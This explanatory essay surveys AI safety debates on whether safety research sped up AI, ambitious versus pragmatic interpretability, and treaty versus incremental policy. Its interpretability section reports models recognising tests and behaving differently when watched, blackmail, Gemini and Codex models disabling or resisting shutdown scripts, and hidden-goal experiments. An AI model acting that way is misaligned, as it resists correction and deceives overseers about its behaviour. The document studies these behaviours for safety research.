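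Ngo's judgements about people's motives deserve the same caution. He cited the publication of OpenAI's paper on scaling laws, which showed that language models improve predictably with size, as a case where Dario Amodei (then at OpenAI, now head of Anthropic) was unwilling to hold back research that would speed up AI. He withdrew the claim after a reader replied that OpenAI had held the paper back for about six months.

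### Using up the dry tinder

Some safety researchers accepted that their work would speed up AI and argued that this was an advantage because it reduced the overhang, meaning progress that people could make quickly but haven't made yet. If developers neglect an easy method for years, somebody will eventually pick it up and AI will improve in a jump. Christiano used this argument for RLHF. He wrote that without RLHF, people would underestimate AI for longer, and change would come faster and more abruptly once they realised their mistake. Elsewhere he compared low investment in AI agents to "dry tinder". He also thought it much safer for the first transformative AI to cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, because a cheaper system would leave developers more room to scale up suddenly afterwards.

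Some invented dates show what the argument needs.

| | First models that show what is coming | Superintelligence | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers hold back | 2032 | 2034 | 2 |
| Researchers push ahead, and easy progress runs out | 2028 | 2033 | 5 |
| Researchers push ahead, and progress builds on itself | 2028 | 2030 | 2 |

If easy progress runs out, pushing ahead means the world loses one year but gains three more years to study nearly dangerous models and pass laws about them. Proponents of the argument think these years are worth far more than earlier ones. One estimated that most of the safety community's past work was less than a tenth as valuable as work done closer to the danger. Another guessed that each doubling of this late period might be worth 0.5–1% of the value of the future, so extending it from two years to five would be worth roughly 0.7–1.3%. But if progress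 builds on itself, the world loses four years by pushing ahead and gains nothing.

The argument is less useful to a bridge thinker who is waiting for a theory. Their concern is when superintelligence arrives, and pushing ahead makes it arrive sooner whether or not the argument is correct.

Ngo thinks progress does build on itself, most simply because things take time, so people who start earlier can do more later. Christiano himself had argued that AI would gradually help more and more to improve AI, which means that early progress compounds. For an overhang to shrink, something else must stay scarce and hold progress back. But Ngo jokes that the limiting factor is always whatever "some safety person hasn't decided to work on yet". People in AI safety found reasons to speed up algorithms, investment and public understanding of AI, and some worked on getting American visas for AI researchers.

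The best candidate for a lasting limit was computer chips, because increasing their production takes years, but Ngo thinks this limit looks doubtful too. Investment in AI made up 39% of the growth in America's real GDP in the first nine months of 2025, and much of that money buys chips. Several prominent safety researchers, including Christiano, also now take seriously a "software-only singularity", in which AIs improve themselves very fast without needing more chips. Ngo doesn't expect one, but he argues that people who do can't also defend past acceleration by saying that chips would limit the jump.

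One reader objected that Ngo's simple view misses the argument's point, which was that AI would improve more slowly from month to month once it was close to dangerous, not that it would arrive later. Early work can bring every date forward and still lengthen the last stage, as in the table's second row. This is logically correct, but anyone making the argument still has to explain what will slow the last stage, and that has become harder. Even Marks, who thinks most of Christiano's reasons for working on RLHF look solid in retrospect, called the overhang arguments "bad or half-baked".

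### What would have happened anyway?

Suppose one more year of preparation would lower the risk of catastrophe by h percentage points. A project that lowers the risk by g points but brings superintelligence forward by d years is then worth doing only if

g > h × d.

If h is 2, a project worth 1 point breaks even at six months of acceleration. Nobody knows any of these numbers for RLHF. Defenders of RLHF say that d was small because somebody else would soon have invented it. But then g was small too, since the other inventor would also have supplied the safety benefits. One of Ngo's readers called it "accounting fraud" to treat the benefits of one's work as additional while assuming that the harms would have happened anyway. Another replied that this was ungenerous, and that a company has to keep up with the frontier to have much effect on safety.

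Estimates of one's own effect on the race can also mislead when several people make them at once. For example, three companies might each be able to release a chatbot. Each believes that if it waits, another will release one within months, so it estimates that its own contribution to the race is nearly zero. All three could be right, yet together they would have started the race. Ngo thinks something like this happened, because the people whom researchers at one company worried about were often researchers at another who also cared about alignment.

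He blames a habit of economic thinking, in which people estimate the marginal effect of their own choice and treat everyone else's choices as fixed. He compares it to buying into a stock market bubble and planning to sell before the crash. He wants people to consider social and political effects too, including the norms they set, the people who will copy them and the coalition their work strengthens. His rule of thumb is that people should assume they are choosing for many others as well as themselves. Readers showed that the rule can support opposite conclusions. One asked what would happen if everyone who feared AI left the companies, and expected that people who didn't fear it would build it instead.

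Ngo's opponents also doubt that there was a better path. In a discussion of an earlier post in the series (the one in which Wei Dai recalled MIRI's plan to build a Friendly AI), a reader suggested that alignment researchers advanced capabilities more than alignment because capabilities were much easier to improve, especially when models were weak. Drawing attention to powerful AI was also bound to make some people race towards it. If this explanation is right, it isn't clear that anyone made a mistake.

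A 2026 reply to Ngo, *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, adds that restraint at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic might not have lasted long. On the research group Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, Meta's best open model was one point behind Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in July 2024. A year later, xAI's Grok 4 matched OpenAI's o3. A pledge not to race would therefore have had to include Meta and xAI. These scores show that leads are short, but they are weaker evidence about what would have happened if nobody had released ChatGPT, because Meta and xAI were following an approach that others had already shown to be profitable.

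A few groups are known to have limited what they shared. MIRI kept its research private by default. A group in Prague that studies complex systems noticed in early 2023 that language models had nowhere to write out their reasoning, and chose not to publish the observation. According to one member, the group got roughly no credit for this and struggled for some years to keep staff and raise money. One of the people who persuaded EleutherAI, an open research collective, not to publicise chain-of-thought prompting (asking a model to reason in steps) now says it is unclear whether that made any difference. The technique has since become standard. Restraint by a few people may delay progress by months at most, though for the same reason it is hard to blame any one researcher for years of acceleration.

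Even if Ngo is right about the past, the research he recommends may also speed up AI. He wants people of high integrity to do deep scientific research, and he is excited about agent foundations, the theory that MIRI never completed. But he also believes that science advances through new concepts, and a reader pointed out that if so, good theory should speed up AI as well. Ngo answered that he expects conceptual work to favour alignment much more than the usual research does, but he called his failure to explain why a deep gap in the series. Until he explains this, theorists are relying on the same kind of unproven estimate that he criticises in others.

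It would also help to know how much good the accelerating research did. Marks says he would have made most of Christiano's choices. He accepts that he should change course if those choices made things worse, but he isn't convinced that they did. He can imagine a present in which AIs wreak far more havoc, don't reason in readable English, or are useless for investigating other AIs. Ngo agrees that many things have gone better than he expected, but attributes most of them to luck. When another critic said that anyone alleging harm should say how large it was, Ngo answered that his main evidence was the poor quality of people's reasoning. Poor reasoning may be a reason to distrust them, but it doesn't show whether their research made a catastrophe more likely.

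### Problems that nobody in charge can see

Wei Dai sorts safety work by the kind of problem it addresses, which doesn't require judging a researcher's sincerity. Company heads and politicians can recognise and understand "legible" problems, such as a chatbot that insults its users, but not "illegible" ones. The possibility that an AI's aims might shift once it is far cleverer than people is illegible to most of those who decide when to release a model. Companies tend to hold back a product until they have fixed the faults they can see. If outsiders help to fix those faults sooner, the company releases the product sooner, with the hidden faults still there.

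Suppose a company will release a new system once it has fixed the visible faults, which would take twelve months alone or six with help from safety researchers. If another team needs two years to fix the hidden faults, it will be only a quarter of the way through at release with the researchers' help, rather than halfway.

Raemon, a LessWrong commenter, used Dai's distinction to argue against Marks. Raemon argued that companies will sooner or later run into something like the attack on Hugging Face, and that chief executives will then take notice and researchers will have real misbehaviour to study. In Raemon's view, safety researchers who help companies move faster leave the time after that point about the same, but shorten the time before it, when people could be thinking about problems that nobody will pay to solve. Raemon concluded that commercially useful safety work is probably worse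 than useless, unless somebody has a specific argument to the contrary, such as an overhang or an effect on company culture.

The claim about the time left afterwards is the weak point. One reply noted that a problem can be obvious enough for a company to work on without being obvious enough for every company to stop until it is solved. In a race, earlier work on a visible problem may therefore determine whether a solution exists when a company releases its model. The reply accepted a milder claim, that researchers make less difference on visible problems than they think because companies will eventually work on those anyway. It also recommended making hidden problems visible. Some incremental work does this well. Training a model to have a secret harmful goal, or testing whether a model can hide its abilities, shows people in charge a danger that they had only heard described, and it gives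 the company little to sell.

Work that makes models better at answering people's questions does worse on this count, and Ngo thinks automating alignment research does too. In his view, making models good at alignment research is extremely similar to making them good at capabilities research. He can easily imagine that if companies had tried it a few years ago, they would have produced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* disagrees with much of his account of the history but sympathises with him on this point. Anthropic's experiment with copies of Claude could also speed up capabilities research, to the extent that it teaches a company how to run AI researchers in general.

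People can arrive at some of Ngo's advice without being as ambitious as he is. Anyone with Dai's worry would prefer safety work that a company can't easily sell. Marks, who defends the companies' alignment teams, told readers that speeding up a favourite AI developer was very unlikely to be the best way for them to improve the world. He suggested independent groups such as METR and Redwood Research, government institutes, or the companies' own safety teams instead.

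The 2024 paper *Safetywashing* compared models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general ability and found that on many of them the two rose together. On those benchmarks, a company can make its next model look safer just by making it more capable.

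## Should interpretability researchers aim at full understanding or at useful tools?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how a model produces its answers. The field's most ambitious goal is to reverse-engineer a whole network, so that people could explain any of its answers and predict what it would do in untested situations.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team also used to aim at full understanding. In December 2025 it announced that it had moved to "pragmatic" work, and within days Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, published a defence of ambitious interpretability. Neither side disputes the other's experiments, which makes this the clearest technical case of the disagreement between wall thinkers and bridge thinkers.

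### Taking a network apart

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a long list of numbers. Each layer updates the list, and the model uses the final version to predict the next token. These numbers are called activations. The weights, which stay fixed after training, determine how each layer computes new activations from old ones.

Researchers with access to a model can print out all of its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs, but a single activation rarely represents a concept a person would recognise. One common explanation is superposition, in which the model has more concepts to represent than activations, so it spreads each concept over many activations that other concepts also use.

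To reverse-engineer a model, researchers first have to find features, which are units that correspond to concepts. Then they work out how features combine into a circuit that performs a task, and test the circuit by switching off parts of the model. If they have the right circuit, the model should still manage the task when they switch off everything else, and fail when they switch off the circuit.

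For a few years the most popular tool for finding features was the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train on the first one's activations. It learns a large dictionary of directions, sometimes more than a hundred thousand, and rewrites each list of activations x as a sum of a few of them:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

The d's are the directions and b is a constant. The f's, called latents, measure how strongly each direction is present. Training penalises both the error in the sum and the number of latents above zero. Researchers hope this will make each latent stand for one thing.

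Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind looked for latents that distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, and found that one of the best seemed to respond to question marks. Some of the harmless examples were questions, but all the harmful ones were instructions. The latent's response exposed this flaw in their data, which they then fixed.

### The tests behind the change

Smith and colleagues published the rest of that project in March 2025. They tested whether SAEs could beat simpler methods at a useful task, detecting harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model. They expected SAEs to do best on unfamiliar kinds of request, because a detector that relies on a few meaningful latents should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

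They trained detectors on about 4,000 requests and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. Some were harmful requests inside jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules) that weren't in the training data. Others only looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat an alarming request in capital letters.

The baseline was a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a number learned from labelled examples and adds up the results. It needs no dictionary and takes very little compute. Each score below is the chance that a detector rates a random harmful request above a random harmless one.

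| Detector | Familiar kinds of request | New kinds of request |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| A single SAE latent | Couldn't fit even the training examples | Worse than the probe, though the best latent sometimes came close |
| About 20 SAE latents | Almost as good as the probe | Distinctly worse than the probe |

Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A probe also did worse on an SAE's reconstruction of the activations than on the originals, which suggests that the SAE had lost relevant information.

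The experiment covered only one task, and the researchers weren't sure afterwards that even a perfect SAE should have outperformed the probe, since harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. A critic objected that the experiment tested whether detectors generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, which isn't specific to SAEs. The SAEs had also helped to clean the data, which presumably improved the probe's score.

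But other tests came out much the same way. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, couldn't find any combination of SAEs and standard methods that consistently beat standard methods alone. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they describe a pattern in which promising results for SAEs tricked them at first, then disappeared once they had found a strong baseline. (The two projects aren't fully independent, because Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's team, took part in both.)

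Researchers had mostly judged SAEs by how accurately they reconstructed activations. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested that measure on artificial data with known features. Three of four leading designs captured about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the features. A team could therefore improve reconstruction without learning much more about what a model represents.

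Google DeepMind's team thinks something like this happened to it in 2024. Its December 2025 announcement, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, says the team learned far more from trying SAEs on real tasks than from improving their reconstruction. The team still considers SAEs good for discovering things nobody was looking for, but no longer thinks they justify the effort the field has put into them.

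The team had other reasons for giving up on complete reverse-engineering. Larger SAEs kept capturing concepts that smaller ones had left in the error term, and the error showed no sign of disappearing. When researchers switch off one part of a network to see what it does, other parts compensate and obscure the result. Most existing techniques also work poorly on models that reason at length or use tools. But these newer models cheat and recognise when they are being tested, which gives researchers real misbehaviour to study. The team takes seriously the possibility of AGI within two to five years, and it particularly values work that would be useful by then.

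Its main example of the work it recommends came from Anthropic. In Anthropic's usual alignment tests before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and chose the most ethical action when it recognised one. Anthropic's researchers compared its activations on a pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction that tracked this recognition, then subtracted that direction from the activations. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The researchers understood very little else about the model's internals, and SAEs did no better than this simple subtraction.

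### Choosing a proxy task

Google DeepMind recommends starting from a theory of change and picking a stepping stone on the way, which it calls a North Star. Researchers who want to catch an AI that is plotting against people might choose the ability to find hidden goals in powerful future systems as their North Star. Those systems don't exist yet, so the researchers need a proxy task that they can measure today and that tracks progress towards the North Star. They might train a current model to have a secret goal and ask colleagues who don't know the goal to discover it. The proxy is good enough if success would convince the researchers that they were closer to catching the dangerous AI.

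Researchers should then try the easiest methods first. DeepMind's team did this when investigating why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down partway through a set of maths problems. Team members read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown had absolute priority, the model always complied, so they didn't need to look at its activations.

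Proxy tasks can mislead in several ways, many of which the team itself points out. A lie detector that catches only explicit statements such as "I should lie now" would do very well on a benchmark but miss real strategic deception. In one exercise, the researchers searching for a hidden goal had a dataset that included some obviously suspicious training documents, so some of their solutions amounted to a clever text search. Even the Sonnet 4.5 result might be misleading. If the direction Anthropic subtracted also contained something related to misbehaviour, subtracting it could have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it, though the team doubts that this happened.

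In the same project, several other directions completely stopped Sonnet 4.5 from mentioning that it was in a test, but didn't bring out the blackmail that the successful one did. A team that judged its work by how rarely the model mentioned tests would have been satisfied with any of them, and could easily have stopped too early.

A proxy can also stop being useful as models change. Researchers sometimes extract a secret by forcing a model to begin its answer with words such as "My secret plan is". One reader of the announcement expected this to stop working as models become more coherent and learn to look out for it, and would rather test the method on a model deliberately taught about the trick. Google DeepMind is wary of relying on such artificial models, because researchers can end up studying quirks that real systems don't share.

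Another reader defended the drunk in Wentworth's streetlight joke, arguing that if the keys are under the lamp, he will find them faster there. Looking there is sensible if he is prepared to move on. The team tries to make researchers move on by limiting free exploration to about two weeks, after which they should find a proxy task that confirms their insight or consider dropping the project. This limit may suit an experiment on a finished model, but it would rule out most attempts to build a new theory.

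### The case for full understanding

Gao gives two reasons for trying to understand networks completely. The first is that behaviour often can't settle the most important questions, because a scheming model and an honest one may act alike until it matters. The second is that each experiment from outside gives only a little information, and the picture stays confusing. He compares this to debugging a program by having it print a few messages. Someone who switches to a debugger, which shows the program's state at every step, suddenly notices how many of their assumptions were wrong.

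His other reason is that AGI will probably look very different from current models. People who know why a safety method works can judge whether it will still work on a new system, or at least get some warning before it fails. Without that knowledge, they are like someone who repairs software by changing settings until the problem goes away. He thinks researchers in the field already know that many pragmatic methods will break at some point and are hoping the methods last long enough. DeepMind's own shutdown example slightly supports his argument. Some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt, and DeepMind's researchers could only guess why because they had no access to the models.

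Gao's evidence that full understanding is possible comes mainly from his own team. A month earlier, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) had tried to avoid superposition instead of untangling it afterwards. They trained small language models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand stayed nonzero, so each neuron had just a few connections. Most of the models had eight layers and represented each token as a list of 2,048 numbers.

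The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model had to choose between two ways of continuing some code. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it. They froze everything outside the circuit at its average activation and measured the circuit's size by counting its connections. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well. When the researchers removed only the circuit, performance on the task fell sharply.

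One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes (neurons and other small components) and 9 connections. An early neuron responds to any opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later layer uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it determines which mark the model writes.

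A second circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text instead of counting them. The researchers correctly predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. Long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability. The researchers could also cause errors in the sparse model by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before the list.

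These predictions meet Google DeepMind's own standard, under which hand-made examples that trick a model count as evidence that somebody has understood it. The two sides therefore partly agree about what counts as evidence. Gao agrees that a field needs ways to measure its progress, but thinks ambitious work already has them. He says that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests he and others have devised, so researchers have to use weaker tests for now and gradually make them stricter.

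The main drawback of sparse models is the computing power they need, which Gao and colleagues estimate at 100 to 1,000 times that of a dense model of the same ability. If a dense model cost $100 million to train, its sparse equivalent would cost $10 billion to $100 billion. The team doesn't expect sparse models ever to reach the frontier, and it has had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

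It proposes two ways around this. One is to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. In an early test, the researchers changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the dense model, which became much more likely to write a single mark where a double one belonged. The other is to start with small models and work upwards. Gao thinks that a fully interpretable GPT-1, a model from 2018, would teach researchers a lot about how to make an interpretable GPT-2. He hopes that this ambitious work will become incremental.

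Later work has made the first step look sounder. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that people can explain many of the nonzero weights in sparse models one at a time. This wasn't true of dense models, the kind that companies sell.

### Can anyone explain a whole model?

A commenter under Gao's reply asked what full understanding would even mean. If it means that a person could answer any question about an AI, the commenter thought it looked unattainable, because the AI has absorbed much of the world's detail and no human can hold it all. The person could perhaps take a long time over each question and look up only the relevant parts, but to be sure of the answer, they would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network undermines it, which would again involve all the detail. If the aim is only to give more reliable answers than other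 methods do, the commenter saw no reason to call it ambitious.

Gao and colleagues also admit that more capable models may do complex things in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". Their results so far don't show whether this is true, because they chose tasks that looked simple and knew in advance what each circuit was for. They explained three circuits by hand, and each took about a day. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the team thinks the circuit would be hard to trace without examples of the task. Safety researchers worry most about behaviour that nobody has thought to write a task for, so they would not have such examples.

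The value of partly understanding a model depends on what interpretability researchers want to find out. If researchers can explain 95% of what a model computes, they have a good chance of finding signs of a particular kind of deception, and reaching 96% slightly improves that chance. If they want to prove that the model has no harmful goal at all, the extra point hardly helps, because the goal could be in the part they still can't explain. Incremental work suits the first task and ambitious work suits the second, so a researcher's choice between them should depend on whether the early, imperfectly hidden forms of misalignment are the ones that matter.

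The two sides may not be far apart in practice. Google DeepMind says reverse-engineering should continue as one bet among several, and its team members differ on how much weight to give basic science. Its recommendation is about what one additional researcher should work on. The commenter who doubted Gao's goal liked most of the projects Gao listed, and thought many of them were more likely than pragmatic work to carry over to very different AIs.

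### What the scores leave out

Some of the strongest criticism of pragmatic work concerned motives and incentives. Commenting on Google DeepMind's announcement, Richard Ngo doubted that people can plan important discoveries by asking how each will be useful. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict, before inventing their theories, how those theories would change the world, and then considering only plans that might work within ten years. He also feared that most of the field now optimised for one goal, to "write a really persuasive memo to send to politicians", and that pragmatic interpretability was another step in that direction.

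Rohin Shah, who works at DeepMind and helped with the SAE tests, objected that Ngo was ignoring people who simply believe that modest methods can lower the risk a lot. Ngo then clarified that he distinguishes three kinds of work: science that might reveal something fundamental about intelligence, engineering that makes models more aligned, and work that helps mainly through politics. Pragmatic interpretability is supposed to be engineering, but he expects that much of it may end up as politics. For example, a project to stop models from acting differently in tests could become part of a method for fixing them, or a way of getting better evidence to show politicians and company heads.

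The Sonnet 4.5 experiment shows this is a real possibility. It gave Anthropic a more accurate measure of how the model behaves but didn't make the model behave better. Still, better evidence has some value to an engineer, because a developer can't fix misbehaviour that its tests fail to detect. The same case gives more support to Ngo's point about curiosity, since the project began when the researchers wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Jack Lindsey, who leads the team, told DeepMind's researchers that he finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not particularly helpful along the way.

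Shah was also surprised that Ngo puts the chance of catastrophe below 50%. He argued that someone in the middle of Yudkowsky's S-shaped curve should expect many kinds of ordinary engineering to help. Ngo acknowledged that his combination of views is rare. He thinks that engineering may well reduce the risk, but only if people get lucky, and that it can easily do harm. He considers interpretability and agent foundations about the only robustly good parts of AI safety.

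In 2026 a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum made a narrower argument, that researchers in pragmatic interpretability try to judge work both by how well it helps them understand a model and by how well it helps them change the model's behaviour, and that the second standard will displace the first. Looking inside a model takes a lot of resources, and researchers who do it will often lose if they have to compete on the same task with people who just rewrite the prompt, even when they have learned something the others haven't. The projects that survive will then be the ones that perform best on the task. The writer's example was a method in which one language model describes another's activations in words. Its inventors say that the description may include things that aren't in the activations, and that nobody can trace which part of an activation produced which part of the description.

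Google DeepMind has a partial answer, because it allows proxy tasks that test understanding directly, such as predicting what an intervention will do. But it also says that people should judge reverse-engineering by how much it helps with tasks. A funder following that rule could have dropped the sparse-circuit work, which costs far more than simpler methods and has not yet solved a safety problem.

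### Training an AI to do the explaining

*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, which appeared about two weeks after Gao's reply, proposes a middle course. It criticises pragmatic researchers for paying too little attention to how networks build complex computations out of simpler ones, and calls the ambitious approach indirect and perhaps impossible. It suggests instead training an AI assistant on a task that the assistant can do well only by learning how another model works internally, and designing the assistant so that people can access what it has learned.

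In the post's example, the assistant has to predict a model's behaviour from its activations. Its encoder compresses the activations into a short list of concepts. Its decoder then uses only that list to predict what the model will do or answer a person's questions about it. Developers can train the pair on huge amounts of ordinary web text, so it should improve with more data and computing power, unlike reverse-engineering by hand.

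The decoder has only the short list to work from, so it can't as easily invent an explanation, and people can inspect the list themselves. But any full understanding would belong to the assistant, and humans would have only its answers. Anyone hoping to use interpretability to decide whether an AI is trustworthy would first have to decide whether to trust the assistant. The post suggests rewarding assistants for claims that humans can test, which helps with questions that have a checkable answer, but not much with whether a model would turn against people once it had the power to.

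### Reading unspoken words

The most striking result of 2026 so far doesn't clearly favour either side. In July Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduces a tool called the Jacobian lens. The researchers measured how a small change in the activations h at a given layer would affect the model's final layer, at the current token and later ones, and averaged the effect over a thousand prompts. The result is a matrix J for each layer. They then calculate

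softmax(W × norm(J × h)),

where W is the matrix that the model normally uses to turn its final activations into scores for each token. The output is a ranked list of words that the activations dispose the model to say, now or later, even if it never says them.

When Sonnet 4.5 read fabricated search results, the list included "fake" and "injection". In models trained to misbehave, words such as "secretly" and "trick" appeared. The researchers could also swap one concept for another. When they gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced its internal "Spanish" with "French", it said the language was French and the country's old currency was the franc, but it kept writing in Spanish.

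The tool is useful for safety checks even though it doesn't give a complete account of the network, which fits the pragmatic view. The representations it picks out account for less than 10% of the variation in any layer's activations, according to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Nanda replicated some of the findings on an open model. But the research started from a neuroscientific theory of consciousness rather than a proxy task, which is closer to the open-ended curiosity that Ngo wants to protect.

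It also partly answers his fear about persuasion. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved even without interruptions, and most of the improvement disappeared when they removed the new concepts from its activations. This is engineering in Ngo's sense because it improved a model's behaviour rather than just documenting a problem.

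Gao's concern still applies, because the lens finds only concepts that fit in a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the model. Anthropic says that most of what a model does, including speaking fluently and recalling simple facts, doesn't involve these representations. An inspector who sees "trick" on the list has good reason to investigate, but could also miss a problem because the list covers only a small part of the model.

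## Should campaigners ask for a treaty or for smaller measures?

In politics, as in interpretability, people who agree about the danger disagree about how much to attempt at once. Some ask governments to stop anyone in the world from building superintelligence. Others ask for measures that a legislature or a company could adopt this year, such as company safety policies, technical standards, and disclosure and audit laws like Illinois's SB 315. Campaigners also have to decide how bluntly to talk about extinction, and people who argue about how much to ask for are often arguing about that instead.

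### What a halt would require

MIRI's Technical Governance Team has answered in detail Yudkowsky's question about the minimum policy that would prevent extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt the advance of AI, possibly for decades, until people can build superintelligence safely. They measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it uses (FLOP).

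| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Forbidden |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | Allowed |
| Keeping more than 16 H100 chips together (about $500,000 worth in 2025) | Allowed only in a monitored facility |
| Research that advances towards superintelligence or would help people evade inspectors | Forbidden |
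| Developing self-driving cars and other narrow applications | Allowed |

These limits are low. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so people could keep using it but nobody could train another model on that scale. The limit on chips would make cheating slow, because sixteen H100s running at half their top speed would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations.

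The ban on research follows from some simple arithmetic. Past trends suggest that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three every year. After n years, a model that once took 10²⁴ operations would take

10²⁴ / 3ⁿ,

which falls below the limit for unmonitored training in a little over four years. The sixteen chips could then do the job in about a week. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research, but they see no other way to keep the limits on training meaningful. They think it is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills, and inspectors could interview them and encourage whistleblowers.

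If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to other ways of disrupting the work. The team admits that under the agreement, members would forgo useful AI, America would give up its lead, secrets might leak, and an authoritarian government could misuse the powers the agreement creates. It thinks the race carries a greater risk of tyranny, since one to ten people might end up controlling an aligned superintelligence.

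Much of this plan does look like a temporary measure. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that a pact between the two countries would last perhaps a couple of years if nobody enforced it elsewhere. But they also think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, though it might not be enough. Because neither government is ready to sign, they propose a staged route that begins with transparency and confidence-building measures. So even the people who ask for the most see some value in smaller measures, provided these lead to larger ones.

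*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) breaks down the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares. It concludes that Yudkowsky and Soares argue for the danger far more fully than for two other claims their case needs: that a treaty is the best way to avert catastrophe, and that countries must adopt one now. On timing, Scher and colleagues argue that the longer governments wait, the more chips they have to find and the more secret facilities may exist. Once somebody has trained a dangerous model, inspectors would also have to control how people use it, which would be much more invasive than controlling training.

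### Briefing lawmakers one at a time

ControlAI tries to create the political will that such a treaty needs. Its staff meet legislators individually, explain the risk of extinction from superintelligence, and ask for public support. The campaign started in Britain in December 2024 with no parliamentary contacts. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) states that the group had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices by March 2026. ControlAI later raised the number of lawmakers to more than 300, across the US, the UK, Canada and Germany.

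ControlAI asks for less in Britain than its reputation suggests. Lawmakers who sign its *Campaign Statement* in the UK acknowledge that experts have warned of extinction, agree that superintelligence would compromise national and global security, and call for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. They don't ask for a ban or a treaty, whereas lawmakers who sign the Canadian statement ask for an international prohibition with verification. The British signatures therefore show that lawmakers will endorse a blunt description of the danger, but not that they would support a ban or a treaty.

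By May 2026 the British statement had 125 signatories, 93 of them at Westminster and the rest in the devolved legislatures. In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, lgonza compared the campaign with eight others in Britain and judged it among the fastest. About three full-time staff did the work, and nearly half of the uncommitted politicians they met agreed to sign. But politicians who agree to a meeting are probably easier to persuade than those who don't. The analysis also discloses a conflict of interest, since its two writers belong to a group that ControlAI staff helped to found.

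The comparison is less favourable to ControlAI among members of the House of Commons alone. ControlAI had the support of about 47 after sixteen months, or 35 a year. Zero Hour, a climate campaign, won 192 in about five and a half years, also 35 a year. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on leaving the European Union, signed up 87 in its first year. Both of these other campaigns had the advantage of a familiar cause, whereas hardly any legislator anywhere had endorsed a warning about extinction from AI. ControlAI's pace still looks good for a small team working on an unfamiliar subject, but it isn't extraordinary.

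Signatures are also much easier to get than laws. When ControlAI had 35 signatories in the Commons, a critic pointed out that 33 MPs had recently signed a motion about chatbots and mental health. The critic looked up five of ControlAI's signatories at random and found that only one had spoken publicly about superintelligence. Someone else in the same discussion said that getting a politician to sign a vague statement may require only their attention, while passing a law that stops companies making money requires agreement with the underlying view of the world.

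Some supporters have since gone further. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, drafted an amendment with ControlAI's help that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. In September 2026, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back Sobel's proposed ban on superintelligence. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

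| Request to the British government, 2026 | Known support |
|---|---|
| Restrict chatbots that could harm people's mental health | 33 MPs |
| Introduce binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems | 47 or so MPs, a similar number of peers, and 32 members of devolved legislatures |
| Give ministers power to shut down AI systems in an emergency | Sobel and 11 other MPs |
| Ban superintelligence | More than 70 MPs and peers |

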